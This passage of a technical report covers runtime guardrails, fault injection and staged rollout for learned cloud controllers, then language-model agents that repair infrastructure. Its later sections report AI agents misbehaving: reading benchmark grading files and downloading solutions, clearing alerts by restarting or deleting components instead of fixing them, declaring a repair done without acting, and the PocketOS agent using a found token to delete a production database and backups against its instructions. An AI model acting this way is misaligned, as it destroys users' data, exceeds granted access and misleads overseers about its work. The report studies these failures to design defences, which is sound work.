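These conditions favour the checks. The researchers chose faults that the checks were designed to catch, such as impossible readings or a model stuck on one answer, and generally introduced them one at a time. They argue that one server is enough because agents on different servers work independently. One server is reasonable for testing how a check responds, but it can't show how often such faults occur across a cloud or how often the checks would raise false alarms.

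### The memory test

The clearest comparison of early checks with an end-to-end guardrail comes from the test in which the memory agent's workload alternated between working and sleeping. The workload was hard to learn because each switch changed which parts of memory were busy.

The agent's objective was 80% local accesses. It met this objective 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them.

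The guardrail and the accuracy check helped at different moments. The guardrail immediately ended two sudden violations, while an agent without it had to wait for its next learning period, up to 38 seconds later. An accuracy check could not have ended these violations, because the blocks were already in the wrong place.

The later violation occurred because the model kept making wrong predictions, and the guardrail alone took several minutes to end it. With the accuracy check on, SOL replaced the bad predictions with defaults, and this violation did not occur.

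Agents that scanned all of memory at the fastest rate still violated the objective when a workload's behaviour changed, because even perfect information about current accesses would not have shown what programs would use next. Agents that scanned everything at the slowest rate did far worse, and in one case met the objective only 9% of the time.

### When a bad model does no harm

A bad model often does no harm, though the case for early checks assumes that it will. For example, the broken model that always overclocked did not harm the busy data store. It would have failed a check of whether it adapted to its workload, but it would probably have passed SOL's check, which compares rewards, because overclocking was earning a good one. A model-side check causes fewer pointless interruptions if it measures how much harm the model's mistakes do. The broken model was still a risk, because the workload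 could have gone idle at any time and the model would have kept the processor at full speed.

Checks for input changes are less directly tied to harm. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), statistical tests for such changes do not account for the model's performance, so they can raise false alarms and lead to needless retraining.

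For example, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. They then applied it to later records, half a year at a time. The data changed over the years, but the model's accuracy barely fell, so an alarm would have been a mistake.

Their own detector, D3M, measures disagreement between models instead. It generates many slightly different versions of the model, all consistent with the training data, and finds the version that most often disagrees with the main one. It raises an alarm if this rate is higher than nearly all the rates recorded on familiar data. It rarely raised an alarm on the later hospital records, but it detected real declines when the researchers took a model trained on younger adults and tested it on older patients.

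D3M works without the right answers, so it would suit agents that learn the outcome late or never. However, it is unreliable with little data. On a heart-disease dataset where accuracy had fallen, it raised an alarm in 69% of tests with 50 patients, and this figure varied widely between runs. A core lender makes 40 predictions a second, so collecting 50 would take 1.25 seconds. By then its guardrail would usually have detected a severe shortage of cores.

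### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing models

Researchers proposed both kinds of warning for learned network controllers before SOL existed. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) studied Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality for each few-second segment of streamed video. If the quality is too high for the connection, the video freezes. Their fallback was a simple rule that chooses quality based on how much video is already downloaded.

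They compared three warning signs:

- Recent network speeds look unlike those in the training data.
- Five copies of the agent, trained from different random starting points, recommend different actions.
- Five estimates of how well the agent will do from here disagree.

Stopping Pensieve took more than one odd reading. The test for unfamiliar speeds, for instance, had to fail three times in a row, which takes about 12 seconds of video. The team adjusted the other two thresholds so that all three methods performed equally well on familiar networks.

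The tests used two sets of recordings from mobile networks and four artificial sets. When Pensieve ran on the kind of network it had trained on, it beat the simple rule in all six cases. The protected versions did better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone, so the warnings reduced performance somewhat when nothing was wrong.

The other 30 combinations tested Pensieve on a different network from the one used for training. In these, it usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random. All three warnings improved its average and worst results, and the test for unfamiliar speeds improved both the most. The warning based on disagreement about future performance gave the best individual results, because it sometimes let Pensieve keep running on a new network that it could handle.

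Disagreement about actions was much less useful, and on average it did worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect this is because several good policies can recommend different actions in the same situation. Copies of the agent then disagree even on familiar networks, so the threshold has to be so loose that it misses real trouble.

These methods are harder to apply to an agent that keeps learning. Pensieve had a fixed set of training data, so "unfamiliar" had a clear meaning. The core lender's model keeps adapting to its customers' behavior, and if the reference adapted with it, a gradual deterioration could come to count as normal. The disagreement tests also took 3 to 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for a decision every few seconds but would use more than a tenth of the core lender's 25-millisecond window.

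### Correcting individual decisions

Switching to a fallback gives up everything the agent does well. Some newer systems leave the agent running and change only the decisions that look dangerous.

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) first search for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several older methods. Unlike a plain impact metric, this difference in performance, called regret, separates the controller's mistakes from conditions in which every method does badly.

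ReGuard compares what the controller and the best older method did in each of these cases, and turns the differences into short rules. While the controller runs, a rule can make its decisions bolder or more cautious. If no rule applies, the controller's decision is left unchanged.

The search found that in the worst cases, Park, a controller that assigns jobs to servers, sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, even though at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. The resulting rules direct Park towards the fast servers when a small job arrives while the slow server is backed up and a fast one is free.

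Hè and colleagues tested ReGuard on three controllers, including Pensieve, which lost 43 to 64% of achievable performance in the worst cases. The first set of rules recovered 79 to 85% of that loss. Performance under ordinary conditions stayed the same or improved slightly, whereas retraining the controllers on the difficult cases often made it worse. The checks are fast enough to run before every decision. For Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data, they raised decision time from 41% to about 50% of the available 10 milliseconds.

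Stricter rules don't always improve service. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) adds similar rules to video controllers on Starlink satellite connections. With one controller, stricter rules reduced the share of severely disrupted viewing sessions from 12.33% to 11.01%, but lowered the overall quality score by 0.9%. With another controller, Pensieve, the rules improved both measures, because avoiding long freezes raised the score more than the loss of picture quality lowered it.

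### Galileo: bounding latency in advance

A check can also estimate response times under worse conditions. Saxena, Vipat and colleagues built Galileo to do this for learned controllers of multi-service applications. Before the controller acts, Galileo estimates the highest P99 response time that could follow if every service became slower and every request rate rose by up to a set percentage. If the estimate exceeds the objective, Galileo replaces the action.

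For example, the queueing formula from earlier gives a P99 of 46 milliseconds for a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. That is well within a 100-millisecond objective, so an impact guardrail would not act yet. But if capacity fell by 5% and arrivals rose by 5%, the service could handle 950 requests a second and would receive 945, and P99 would rise to 921 milliseconds. Raising capacity now to about 1,043 requests a second, an increase of less than 5%, would keep P99 within 100 milliseconds even then.

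Real requests pass through several services, and their capacities are hard to measure. Saxena, Vipat and colleagues therefore work from response times:

1. They fit a standard probability curve, a gamma distribution, to recent response times for each type of request.
2. They make ten sets of small changes to the controller's settings and wait 20 seconds after each to learn how the curve responds.
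3. They use these responses to estimate the curve under the worst combination of changes, and read off its 99th percentile.
4. If a proposed action would put that figure above the objective, they adjust the action step by step until it no longer does.

The controller uses the previous estimates during the second step, which takes about three and a half minutes. Galileo also uses the bound in training, where the controller receives a penalty for unsafe actions and a signal based on how the estimated bound compares with the objective.

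The tests used two benchmark applications on a 64-core cluster, with five one-hour traffic patterns and an objective of 100 milliseconds. Compared with Autothrottle alone, Galileo reduced violations by 98 to 99% in the hotel application and by 49 to 76% in the social network. On average, it used up to 22% more processor cores. When another program competed for the processors, the reductions fell to 75 to 98% in the hotel application and 5 to 33% in the social network.

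Much of this benefit came from training. Even without replacing actions at run time, the controller cut violations by 93 to 99% in the hotel application and 28 to 60% in the social network. When the team trained a version on measured P99 instead of the estimated bound, about 5% of its requests still missed the objective. This is direct evidence that a controller does better with a forecast of trouble than with a lagging measurement.

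Galileo had a larger downside with TopFull, a learned controller that limits how many requests an application accepts. In the hotel application, violations fell by up to 6%, but the average rate of accepted requests fell by 40%. In the social network, violations fell by 1 to 60%, and the average rate of accepted requests fell by 35%. An operator might well prefer some slow responses to turning away that much traffic.

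The bounds that Saxena, Vipat and colleagues call certificates sometimes fail. They held in 93 to 97% of the conditions tested for changes of up to 5%, and in 75 to 93% for changes of up to 20%. The test excluded periods when traffic changed drastically. Bounds that allow for larger changes can also be very loose. For one type of request, they averaged almost ten times the worst P99 observed, which would lead an operator to buy unneeded capacity. The method does not cover crashed services.

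The method also needs response times, which a cloud provider usually can't see inside a customer's VM. Hè and colleagues object that the method's queueing formulas don't apply to other networking tasks.

In *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) learn which settings are safe in a 5G mobile network. They infer an initial set of safe settings from ordinary monitoring, then widen it through controlled changes. Under standard assumptions, they prove that the settings they accept are safe with a chosen probability. However, they start from a map of how 220 quantities in the network affect one another, and a provider has no such map of its customers' programs.

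### Failures that only the impact metric catches

Any of these early checks can miss a problem if it relies on the same wrong reading, model or assumption as the agent. Suppose a faulty counter in the core lender always misses two busy cores. Customers need six cores, but the counter shows four busy, so the model cautiously predicts that they will need five. The lender leaves them five, all of which are busy, but the counter shows only three. Two cores appear idle, so the model lowers its prediction again. The readings are within range, the predictions are fresh, and the accuracy check passes because it sees idle cores every time. Only the waiting time, which the hypervisor measures separately, shows that customers are short of cores.

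An action can also fail after every check has passed. If the hypervisor takes 200 milliseconds to move cores instead of 10, customers still wait, even if the prediction was correct and timely. An expiry time on the prediction doesn't help, because the prediction was fresh when the agent used it.

Other causes include a server with no spare capacity, two agents that jointly slow a program down, and a reward that leaves out something users need. A crashed service invalidates a latency bound without changing the controller's model. In each case, a check on the model may find nothing wrong while a well-chosen impact metric gets worse.

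The impact metric has to measure the harm that the watchdog is meant to prevent. If a busy program keeps an overclocked processor at high speed for months, the agent can pass every check while the hardware wears out early.

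## Testing the guardrail before relying on it

An agent that works well may run for months without triggering the guardrail, so the code that stops the agent and restores the system hardly ever runs. Engineers therefore have to trigger the guardrail on purpose to test that code. They can limit the risk to customers by first running the guardrail without letting it act, then injecting faults on test servers, rehearsing the fallback under full load, and deploying in steps. An outside reviewer can follow the same procedure with a test server and the provider's recordings.

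### Report-only mode

In report-only mode, also called shadow mode, the guardrail takes its measurements and logs each trigger but does not intervene. Servers without the agent are the best place to start, because every trigger there is false and customers face no extra risk. On servers with the agent, a report-only guardrail does not protect customers, so the provider should keep a simpler protection in place, such as letting the agent borrow at most one core.

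*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes the same practice for a gateway that controls a company's use of language models. The gateway always tracks usage, and enforcement is switched on separately. A rule enabled without first running in shadow mode can block someone immediately, because it also counts earlier usage. A guardrail that keeps a cumulative sum has the same problem, so engineers should reset the total before letting the guardrail act.

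Engineers can also replay a proposed rule over old recordings. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the health checks that every code and configuration change at Meta must pass during release. An engineer editing a check can replay it against 30 days of readings, including known incidents, to see how many incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Over a year, this tool and other improvements cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures by hand and found that false positives were only slightly under-reported. However, looser checks would also produce fewer false positives, and the team does not report how the number of missed faults changed.

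Meta keeps one reading a minute, which is too coarse for testing a guardrail with half-second windows by replay. What a replay contains also depends on the choices of the policy that was running at the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a recording may be unusually easy because the old policy sent the hard work elsewhere.

### Injecting faults

The table lists five faults for the core lender. The expected responses assume the settings described earlier, including that the platform returns the cores if the guardrail stops checking.

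| Fault | How to inject it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Model stuck on the worst action | Make it always predict a demand of one core | The guardrail returns every core within about a second |
| Corrupted counters | Subtract two from each count of busy cores; in other trials, freeze the guardrail's own readings | The guardrail triggers on waiting time; it treats frozen readings as missing and returns the cores |
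| Frozen model thread | Suspend the thread as demand rises | The agent returns the cores after 100 milliseconds without a fresh prediction |
| Unlearnable workload | Switch demand at random between one core and ten | The guardrail triggers, and the cool-down grows if the harm returns |
| Dead guardrail | Kill the guardrail's process, or suspend it, while cores are on loan | The platform returns the cores once the last check is 1.5 seconds old |

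Engineers should run the first four faults both with and without the agent's earlier checks. With the checks on, an accuracy check may catch the stuck model every time, so the guardrail would never act. A run with the same load and no fault provides the baseline.

The faults should begin at random moments, because the core lender's detection delay depends on when in a window the harm starts. They should also vary in severity, and some should come and go. The core lender would get a perfect score on a test with only severe, steady harm, even though it cannot detect harm that fills every other window.

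Engineers disagree about whether to inject faults into live systems. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of this practice, known as chaos engineering, finds that testing in production is generally preferable if the tester can control the fault, but several authors it covers prefer a close copy. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) describes how Netflix limits the damage by injecting faults only into selected components and groups of users. A cloud provider could start on test servers and then repeat some trials on production servers that host only its own VMs.

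### What to record

Each trial should produce three figures:

- Detection delay runs from the start of the harm to the trigger. If the guardrail never triggers, the engineer records a miss and does not leave the trial out of the results.
- Harm before recovery is the number of extra slow requests, compared with the fault-free run, until response times return to normal. This can be well after the trigger if a queue has formed.
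- Benefit lost is the work the agent would have done while it was stopped or restrained.

Suppose the model gets stuck while a search service is receiving 500 queries a second. The guardrail triggers 0.8 seconds later, and response times return to normal 1.2 seconds after the fault began. Of the 600 queries received in that time, 150 are slow, compared with three in the fault-free run, so the harm is 147 slow queries. If the agent would have lent two cores during its 10-second pause, the pause loses 20 core-seconds of benefit.

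### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a provider claims that its guardrail catches at least 99% of a class of faults. A guardrail that catches exactly 99% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The provider therefore needs 299 trials without a miss.

| Claimed detection rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
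|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The confidence level is valid only if the engineer chooses the number of trials and the number of misses allowed in advance, rather than adding trials after a miss until the result looks good enough. The longer test can be worth the time, because even a guardrail that catches 99.9% of faults has only a 74% chance of passing 299 trials without a miss, compared with a 92% chance of passing 473 trials with at most one.

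At a minute per trial, 299 trials take about five hours for each class of fault. The overclocking guardrail triggers only after about 90 seconds of low activity, so it needs longer trials. At five minutes each, 299 trials would take about 25 hours. Replaying the same recording 299 times on one server provides little more evidence than a single trial, so the workload, server and timing all need to vary. If the guardrail catches every fault, the longest delay in the 299 trials is also a 95% confidence upper limit on the P99 detection delay.

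How much a test shows about false triggers depends on its running time. If a guardrail has no false triggers in *T* machine-hours, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per machine-hour, at 95% confidence. A guardrail with no false triggers in 1,000 machine-hours could therefore still have up to about 3 per 1,000 machine-hours, or 300 an hour across 100,000 machines.

Whether 300 triggers an hour is too many depends on the consequences of each one. If each takes 20 core-seconds from the core lender, the total loss would be 6,000 core-seconds an hour, out of 720 million if every machine lends two cores. But if each trigger also opened a case for an engineer, there would be 7,200 cases a day.

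### Why injected faults are not a random sample

The 299 trials support a claim only about the kinds of faults the tester injected, and real faults may differ. Wang, Berger and colleagues tested SOL with faults that its checks were meant to catch, and timed one stall to begin just as a batch of work ended, when it would waste the most power. Such a test can measure how much harm a known fault can do, but not how often real faults are of that kind.

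If a share *c* of real faults belongs to the tested classes, and the guardrail catches 99% of those and a share *u* of the rest, it catches 0.99*c* + *u*(1 − *c*) of all real faults. With *c* at 70%, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 69% to 99%, depending on *u*, and more trials of the same faults would not narrow that range.

Real failures often combine events that nobody would think to inject together. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes one at a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file listing the inputs to a learned model that detects bots. The file then exceeded a limit of 200 inputs, and the software that handles customers' traffic failed. For a time, each five-minute update could produce a good or a bad file, so the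 network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. A tester who corrupted only the values in the file would not have found this fault.

Replaying the provider's own past incidents makes the sample of faults more realistic. Someone who did not design the guardrail should choose some of the faults, and software can generate others at random. The provider should still report results for each class of fault, because an overall detection rate depends on the mix the tester used.

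### Rehearsing the fallback under full load

Mitigations can fail in ways that a test of detection would miss. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes a kill switch that engineers had used successfully several times to disable faulty traffic rules. They had never used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. When they did, the software skipped the rule correctly but crashed when it tried to read the skipped rule's result. The error had been in the code for years, and the resulting outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

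A rehearsal should therefore cover every kind of action the agent can take, at the worst time for undoing it. For the core lender, engineers can make all customers demand all their cores at the same time, then measure how long the cores take to return. For the memory agent, they can fill the fast memory that its mitigation needs before triggering the guardrail. They should also trigger the guardrail on many servers at once, and repeat the rehearsal after the agent has crashed.

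The test should continue until the system has fully recovered. About ten minutes after the main fix in November, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded Cloudflare's dashboard for 50 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* outlines a test for this problem that removes some capacity, releases a controlled backlog with retries, and compares recovery with and without a limit on the returning work. The measurements include response times for new requests and the time to clear the backlog.

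Staff need practice too. Cloudflare set up backup access to 18 key services after its outages, and in April 2026 more than 200 staff took part in a drill that used it.

### Widening deployment in steps

A guardrail can do harm if it triggers falsely or its mitigation is faulty, so it needs its own staged release. Releasing it in stages also provides the running time needed to support a claim about false triggers.

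| Stage | Machine-hours | Possible false triggers across 100,000 machines if the stage has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 machines for 100 hours | 1,000 | Up to 300 an hour |
| 100 machines for a week | 16,800 | Up to 18 an hour |
| 1,000 machines for two weeks | 336,000 | Up to about 1 an hour |
| 10,000 machines for two weeks | 3.36 million | Up to about 2 a day |

These limits assume that false triggers occur independently. They don't cover a shared cause, such as an update that changes a counter on every machine at once.

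A rollout stage that passes without incident provides no evidence about code that never ran. Google released new quota-checking code region by region in 2025, but the faulty part ran only after a policy change, and none occurred during the release, according to Google's incident report, quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Google added the feature on May 29, and the policy change that preceded the outage came on June 12 (quoted in Willison, 2025). A guardrail's mitigation could likewise go unused at every stage, so engineers should force the guardrail to trigger at least once in each.

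Each stage must also last long enough for delayed faults to appear. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes an outage in Microsoft's service for routing and delivering web traffic. A bad configuration passed every health check because it caused a crash only later, during a clean-up task. By then, the release had also overwritten the "last known good" copy meant for recovery. Reloading the configurations took about 4.5 hours. Microsoft added stages, made the checks wait for processing to finish, and lengthened releases from 5–10 minutes to about 45. Earlier that month, the safeguard had blocked another bad configuration, but engineers bypassed it during a manual clean-up.

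Changes to a guardrail's limits need the same staged release as changes to its code. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. For its service that runs customers' code, it starts with customers on free plans.

Comparing servers that run a new version with servers that don't is harder when the agent learns. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data may change during the comparison, and that this change may also have corrupted the new model. A control group accounts for the change in the data, but a model that learned from bad data also needs to be compared with a fixed fallback.

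### What testing before deployment can replace

Some harmful decisions can be screened out before they reach customers. *PerfGuard* (Ammerlaan, Antonius and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in Cosmos, Microsoft's data-analysis platform. A learned model estimated how many rows each step of a query would produce, and the query optimizer used these estimates to choose a plan. The resulting plans made some jobs faster and others slower. Engineers normally tested new optimizer versions by re-running tens of thousands of hand-picked jobs and investigating hundreds of slowdowns, but those jobs did not represent the whole workload.

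PerfGuard relies on the fact that producing a plan is much cheaper than running it. It compares each job's plans with and without the learned model, and a second model predicts the relative change in running time:

Δ = (c − c′) / (c + c′)

Here *c* is the time under the old plan and *c′* the time under the new one. A job that drops from 100 seconds to 60 scores 0.25, and one that rises from 100 to 150 scores −0.2. Jobs predicted to slow down keep the old optimizer, while engineers test some of those predicted to improve.

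The team used 4,000 jobs that had run both ways and kept a fifth for evaluation. The best model correctly predicted the direction of the change only 58% of the time. On Spark, another query engine, the best model caught 21 of the 30 queries that became slower. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 51% to 85%.

Later work has reduced slowdowns without eliminating them. *RELOAD* (2026) reports up to 2.4 times fewer slowdowns than Bao, an earlier learned optimizer. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) finds that companies still hesitate to use learned optimizers in production. *SWatcher+* (2026) judges learned row-count estimates by their effect on query performance and operating costs as well as by their accuracy, which brings testing closer to measuring impact.

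*AIM* (2026) describes an automatic index manager whose engineers replay production traffic on a temporary copy of a database to find serious slowdowns. In production, a separate process checks how much processor time queries use and flags harmful indexes for removal, much as Azure SQL's service did.

Screening reduces how often a guardrail has to act but cannot replace it, because some slowdowns get through and workloads change. Screening is also less useful for the core lender, which has no plan to inspect in advance and whose effect depends on demand over the next 25 milliseconds. Advance testing gives much stronger evidence about fixed parts of the system, such as whether the off switch works and how quickly cores return.

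### Evidence a reviewer should ask to see

- The impact metric, limit, window and cool-down, with the reason for each
- The report-only log, with the number of machine-hours and the cause of each trigger
- Results for every fault trial, including misses, with the earlier checks on and off
- The number of trials planned in advance for each class of fault, and how the trials differed
- A list of past incidents that the guardrail would have caught or missed
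- A timed rehearsal of each mitigation under full load, including recovery and restart
- Proof that the cores came back after an engineer killed the guardrail
- The length of each release stage, the triggers forced during it, and every occasion when someone bypassed the guardrail

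## Language-model agents that operate infrastructure

A language-model agent that repairs a cloud service may restart a program, edit a network setting and delete a storage volume within a few minutes, and never issue the same sequence of commands again. A core lender, by contrast, makes one kind of decision 40 times a second, and a bad one usually delays a customer by a few milliseconds. The repair agent also acts directly on the running system, unlike the language models that write schedulers for the kernel to run.

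The service is often already failing when the agent starts, so a fixed limit on response times would trigger before the agent had done anything. The guardrail has to compare the system with its earlier state instead. Stopping the agent leaves the original fault in place until an engineer arrives, because no simpler policy can take over. Some commands cannot be undone. An agent with administrator rights can also often change the alerts that the guardrail reads.

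### How STRATUS divides the work

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system for services that run on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. It has four agents:

- The detection agent looks for failures in logs, request records and the state of the system.
- The diagnosis agent works out which component is at fault and why.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair and runs the commands.
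- The undo agent reverses the commands if the repair fails.

In STRATUS, a fixed program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next. The first two agents have read-only access. The mitigation agent may make changes, but software checks each command first and rejects interactive commands, chained commands, and destructive actions such as deleting a namespace, which can hold a whole application. Where Kubernetes allows it, STRATUS also does a dry run of a command. In tests with GPT-4o, about a tenth of the agent's commands would have hung without these checks.

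### Transactional No-Regression

STRATUS treats a batch of commands as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. It judges each batch by the severity of the system's state *s*:

µ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

|A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service agreements, and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Chen and colleagues call their rule Transactional No-Regression. It works as follows:

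1. Record the state of the system before the batch.
2. Run the commands, up to a fixed maximum (20 in STRATUS).
3. Measure severity again. Keep the changes if it is no higher than before, and otherwise undo them all.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves work off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and ends at 9, so the changes stay. In another, the agent installs a bad software version, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. The undo agent then brings severity back to 15.

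Each batch either leaves severity no higher than before or returns the system to its prior state, so severity between batches never exceeds its level when the agent started.

The guarantee does not cover what happens while a batch is running. Severity reached 30 in the second example, which would have affected customers. The limit of 20 commands restricts the size of a batch, but not how long it takes or how much harm it does before it finishes. An ordinary impact guardrail could stop a batch partway through when severity passed, say, twice its starting value. A tighter threshold would block useful repairs like the one in the first example, which have to make things worse for a while.

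Severity is also a weighted sum, so STRATUS can keep a repair that reduces one kind of harm but increases another. The outcome depends on the weights, which someone has to choose. Suppose a batch of changes clears four alerts but breaks one service agreement. With equal weights, severity falls by three and STRATUS keeps the changes. If a broken agreement counts five times as much as an alert, severity rises by one and STRATUS undoes them.

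### What the guarantee assumes

STRATUS uses a lock so that only one of its agents writes at a time, but the lock does not stop an engineer or an autoscaler from changing the same service. If an engineer fixes the fault during an agent's batch of changes, severity falls and STRATUS keeps the agent's changes even though they did not help. Separating the engineer's effect from the agent's would require the attribution methods described earlier.

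Undo in STRATUS is meant to restore the earlier state exactly. Kubernetes makes this easier because it continually adjusts the system to match a written description. STRATUS records the description of each resource before changing it, and the undo agent restores these records in reverse order. STRATUS refuses commands that it cannot reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice for an application's own data and for effects outside the system, such as a sent email.

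**Reading data can change it.** *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 infrastructure tasks to 18 combinations of agent software and model. One task was to recover a database from its log of recent changes. Opening the database before copying the log can make the database software discard the entries needed for recovery, and 13 of the 18 combinations damaged evidence in this way at least once.

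The proof for STRATUS assumes that severity reflects the damage, but the severity formula counts only alerts, broken service-level agreements and unhealthy machines. If a batch of changes does harm that causes none of these, STRATUS keeps the changes.

### A failed repair and its reversal

Chen and colleagues publish a full record of one repair to a hotel-booking application. Its databases cannot start because someone reinstalled the application without its storage classes, the settings that tell Kubernetes which kind of disk to create.

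The agent first blamed the application's service directory and declared the problem solved without changing anything. All 117 requests in a test then failed. The agent next found that a database was waiting for a storage class called "geo-storage", which no longer existed. It created one with the driver for Amazon's cloud disks, but the test cluster used local disks, so the database stayed down. The final check found 12 problems, and at least 63 of 117 test requests still failed.

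The undo agent then deleted the new storage class. Kubernetes does not allow the driver of an existing class to be changed, so if the class with the wrong driver had stayed, the correct repair under the same name would have produced an error.

On its second attempt, the agent still had its notes from the first, including the mistaken theory about the directory. It restarted the directory, which didn't help but caused no lasting harm. It then listed the available storage classes, saw that all six of the application's classes were missing, and created them with the local-disk driver. Several components were still failing when it finished. STRATUS waited five minutes and tested again, and all 117 requests succeeded.

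A check made immediately after the repair would have found the service still broken and undone a correct repair. The wait before the check is therefore a setting, like the guardrail's window. Too short a wait causes good repairs to be undone, while a long one leaves customers with bad repairs for longer.

In the record, STRATUS also applies a stricter test than its formal rule. The first attempt apparently left the service no worse than before, so the formal rule would have allowed the useless storage class to stay. In practice, STRATUS checks alerts, test requests and component health after each attempt, and undoes the attempt unless every check passes.

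### What removing undo did

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two collections of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. With GPT-4o, it solved 69.2% of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab and 50% of the 18 in ITBench, compared with 46.2% and 9.2% for the best other agents. In AIOpsLab, STRATUS took an average of 812 seconds and cost $0.88 per problem, while the best alternative took 223 seconds and cost $0.21. With two weaker models, STRATUS solved only 23.1% of the AIOpsLab problems.

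They then removed parts of the system:

| Version, with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 23.1% | 50% |

In AIOpsLab, retrying without undo solved three of 13 problems, only one more than a single attempt did, while retrying with undo solved nine. Failed repairs evidently left obstacles for later attempts, as the wrong storage class would have done. The sample is small, but the difference between retrying with and without undo is large.

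Undo made no difference in ITBench. Restarting the failed components was enough to solve eight of the problems, because the fault simulator no longer recognised a component after a restart. A real configuration error would remain after a restart.

These experiments measured how often STRATUS repaired the fault, but not how often it made a service worse or for how long. They support the claim that undo helps an agent find a repair, but are much weaker evidence of how well it protects customers. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares the STRATUS rule to a rollback mechanism and notes that the evidence for this and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

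Newer models do better, with or without the rule. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 simulated failures. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate, 78.5%, which they credit to its use of undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 75.6% with the same model.

The order reversed when Clark and colleagues added noise (brief, unrelated faults that clear up by themselves). STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. Noise misled every agent's diagnosis and may also have interfered with STRATUS's checks. An unrelated fault during a check can make a good repair look like a failure, and STRATUS then undoes the repair.

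### When the agent can reach the metric

Unlike a core lender, which cannot change how the hypervisor measures waiting times, a repair agent can often change its own measurements, sometimes without any intent to cheat. Severity falls when an alert stops, whether the agent fixed the fault, restarted the component that raised the alert, or deleted the failing service. In ITBench, for example, Clark and colleagues note that a program that restarted components in a loop could clear the alerts in eight of the 18 problems without fixing the defect.

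Agents in *InfraBench* had full administrator rights. A review of 16,511 recorded commands flagged 27 as risky, and 22 of these searched for or read the files that the benchmark used to grade the agents. One combination of agent and model ran the grading script and read the scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. The review was incomplete, so the true number of risky commands could be higher.

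Clark and colleagues hid the fault-injection software from the agents and judged repairs by testing the live system instead of checking its alerts. A provider can run similar tests by sending requests from a machine that the agent has no permission to change. The agent's credentials should not allow it to edit alert rules, and the guardrail should treat a vanished alert as a missing reading until a test request succeeds.

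### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X, and several news organisations reported his account. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Rental businesses lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars.

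The agent was working on a routine task when it encountered a mismatched credential. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that it found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to send the deletion command. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes Crane's complaint that Railway's interface required no confirmation and did not restrict the token to one environment.

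An impact metric would have changed almost as soon as the database was deleted. If every request then failed, a guardrail like the core lender's would have triggered within about a second, and Google's fastest budget alert within about a minute. Neither could have saved the data, because the same command had already deleted the copies that a mitigation would have used to restore it.

A fast trigger would have been far more useful if the damage had been spread over many commands. If an agent deleted 100 databases at nine seconds each, a guardrail that stopped it within a second of the first failure would save 98 of them.

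The STRATUS rule might not have helped either. Its command checks would refuse an irreversible deletion, but they apply only to commands that go through STRATUS's own tools, and the PocketOS agent contacted the provider directly with a token it had found. A limit has to apply to every command, so it must be built into the provider's interface or the token's permissions. Crane drew the same conclusion, describing system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing."

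PocketOS first restored a partial backup that left large gaps. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. A copy had evidently survived, but until then PocketOS's customers worked without their recent records.
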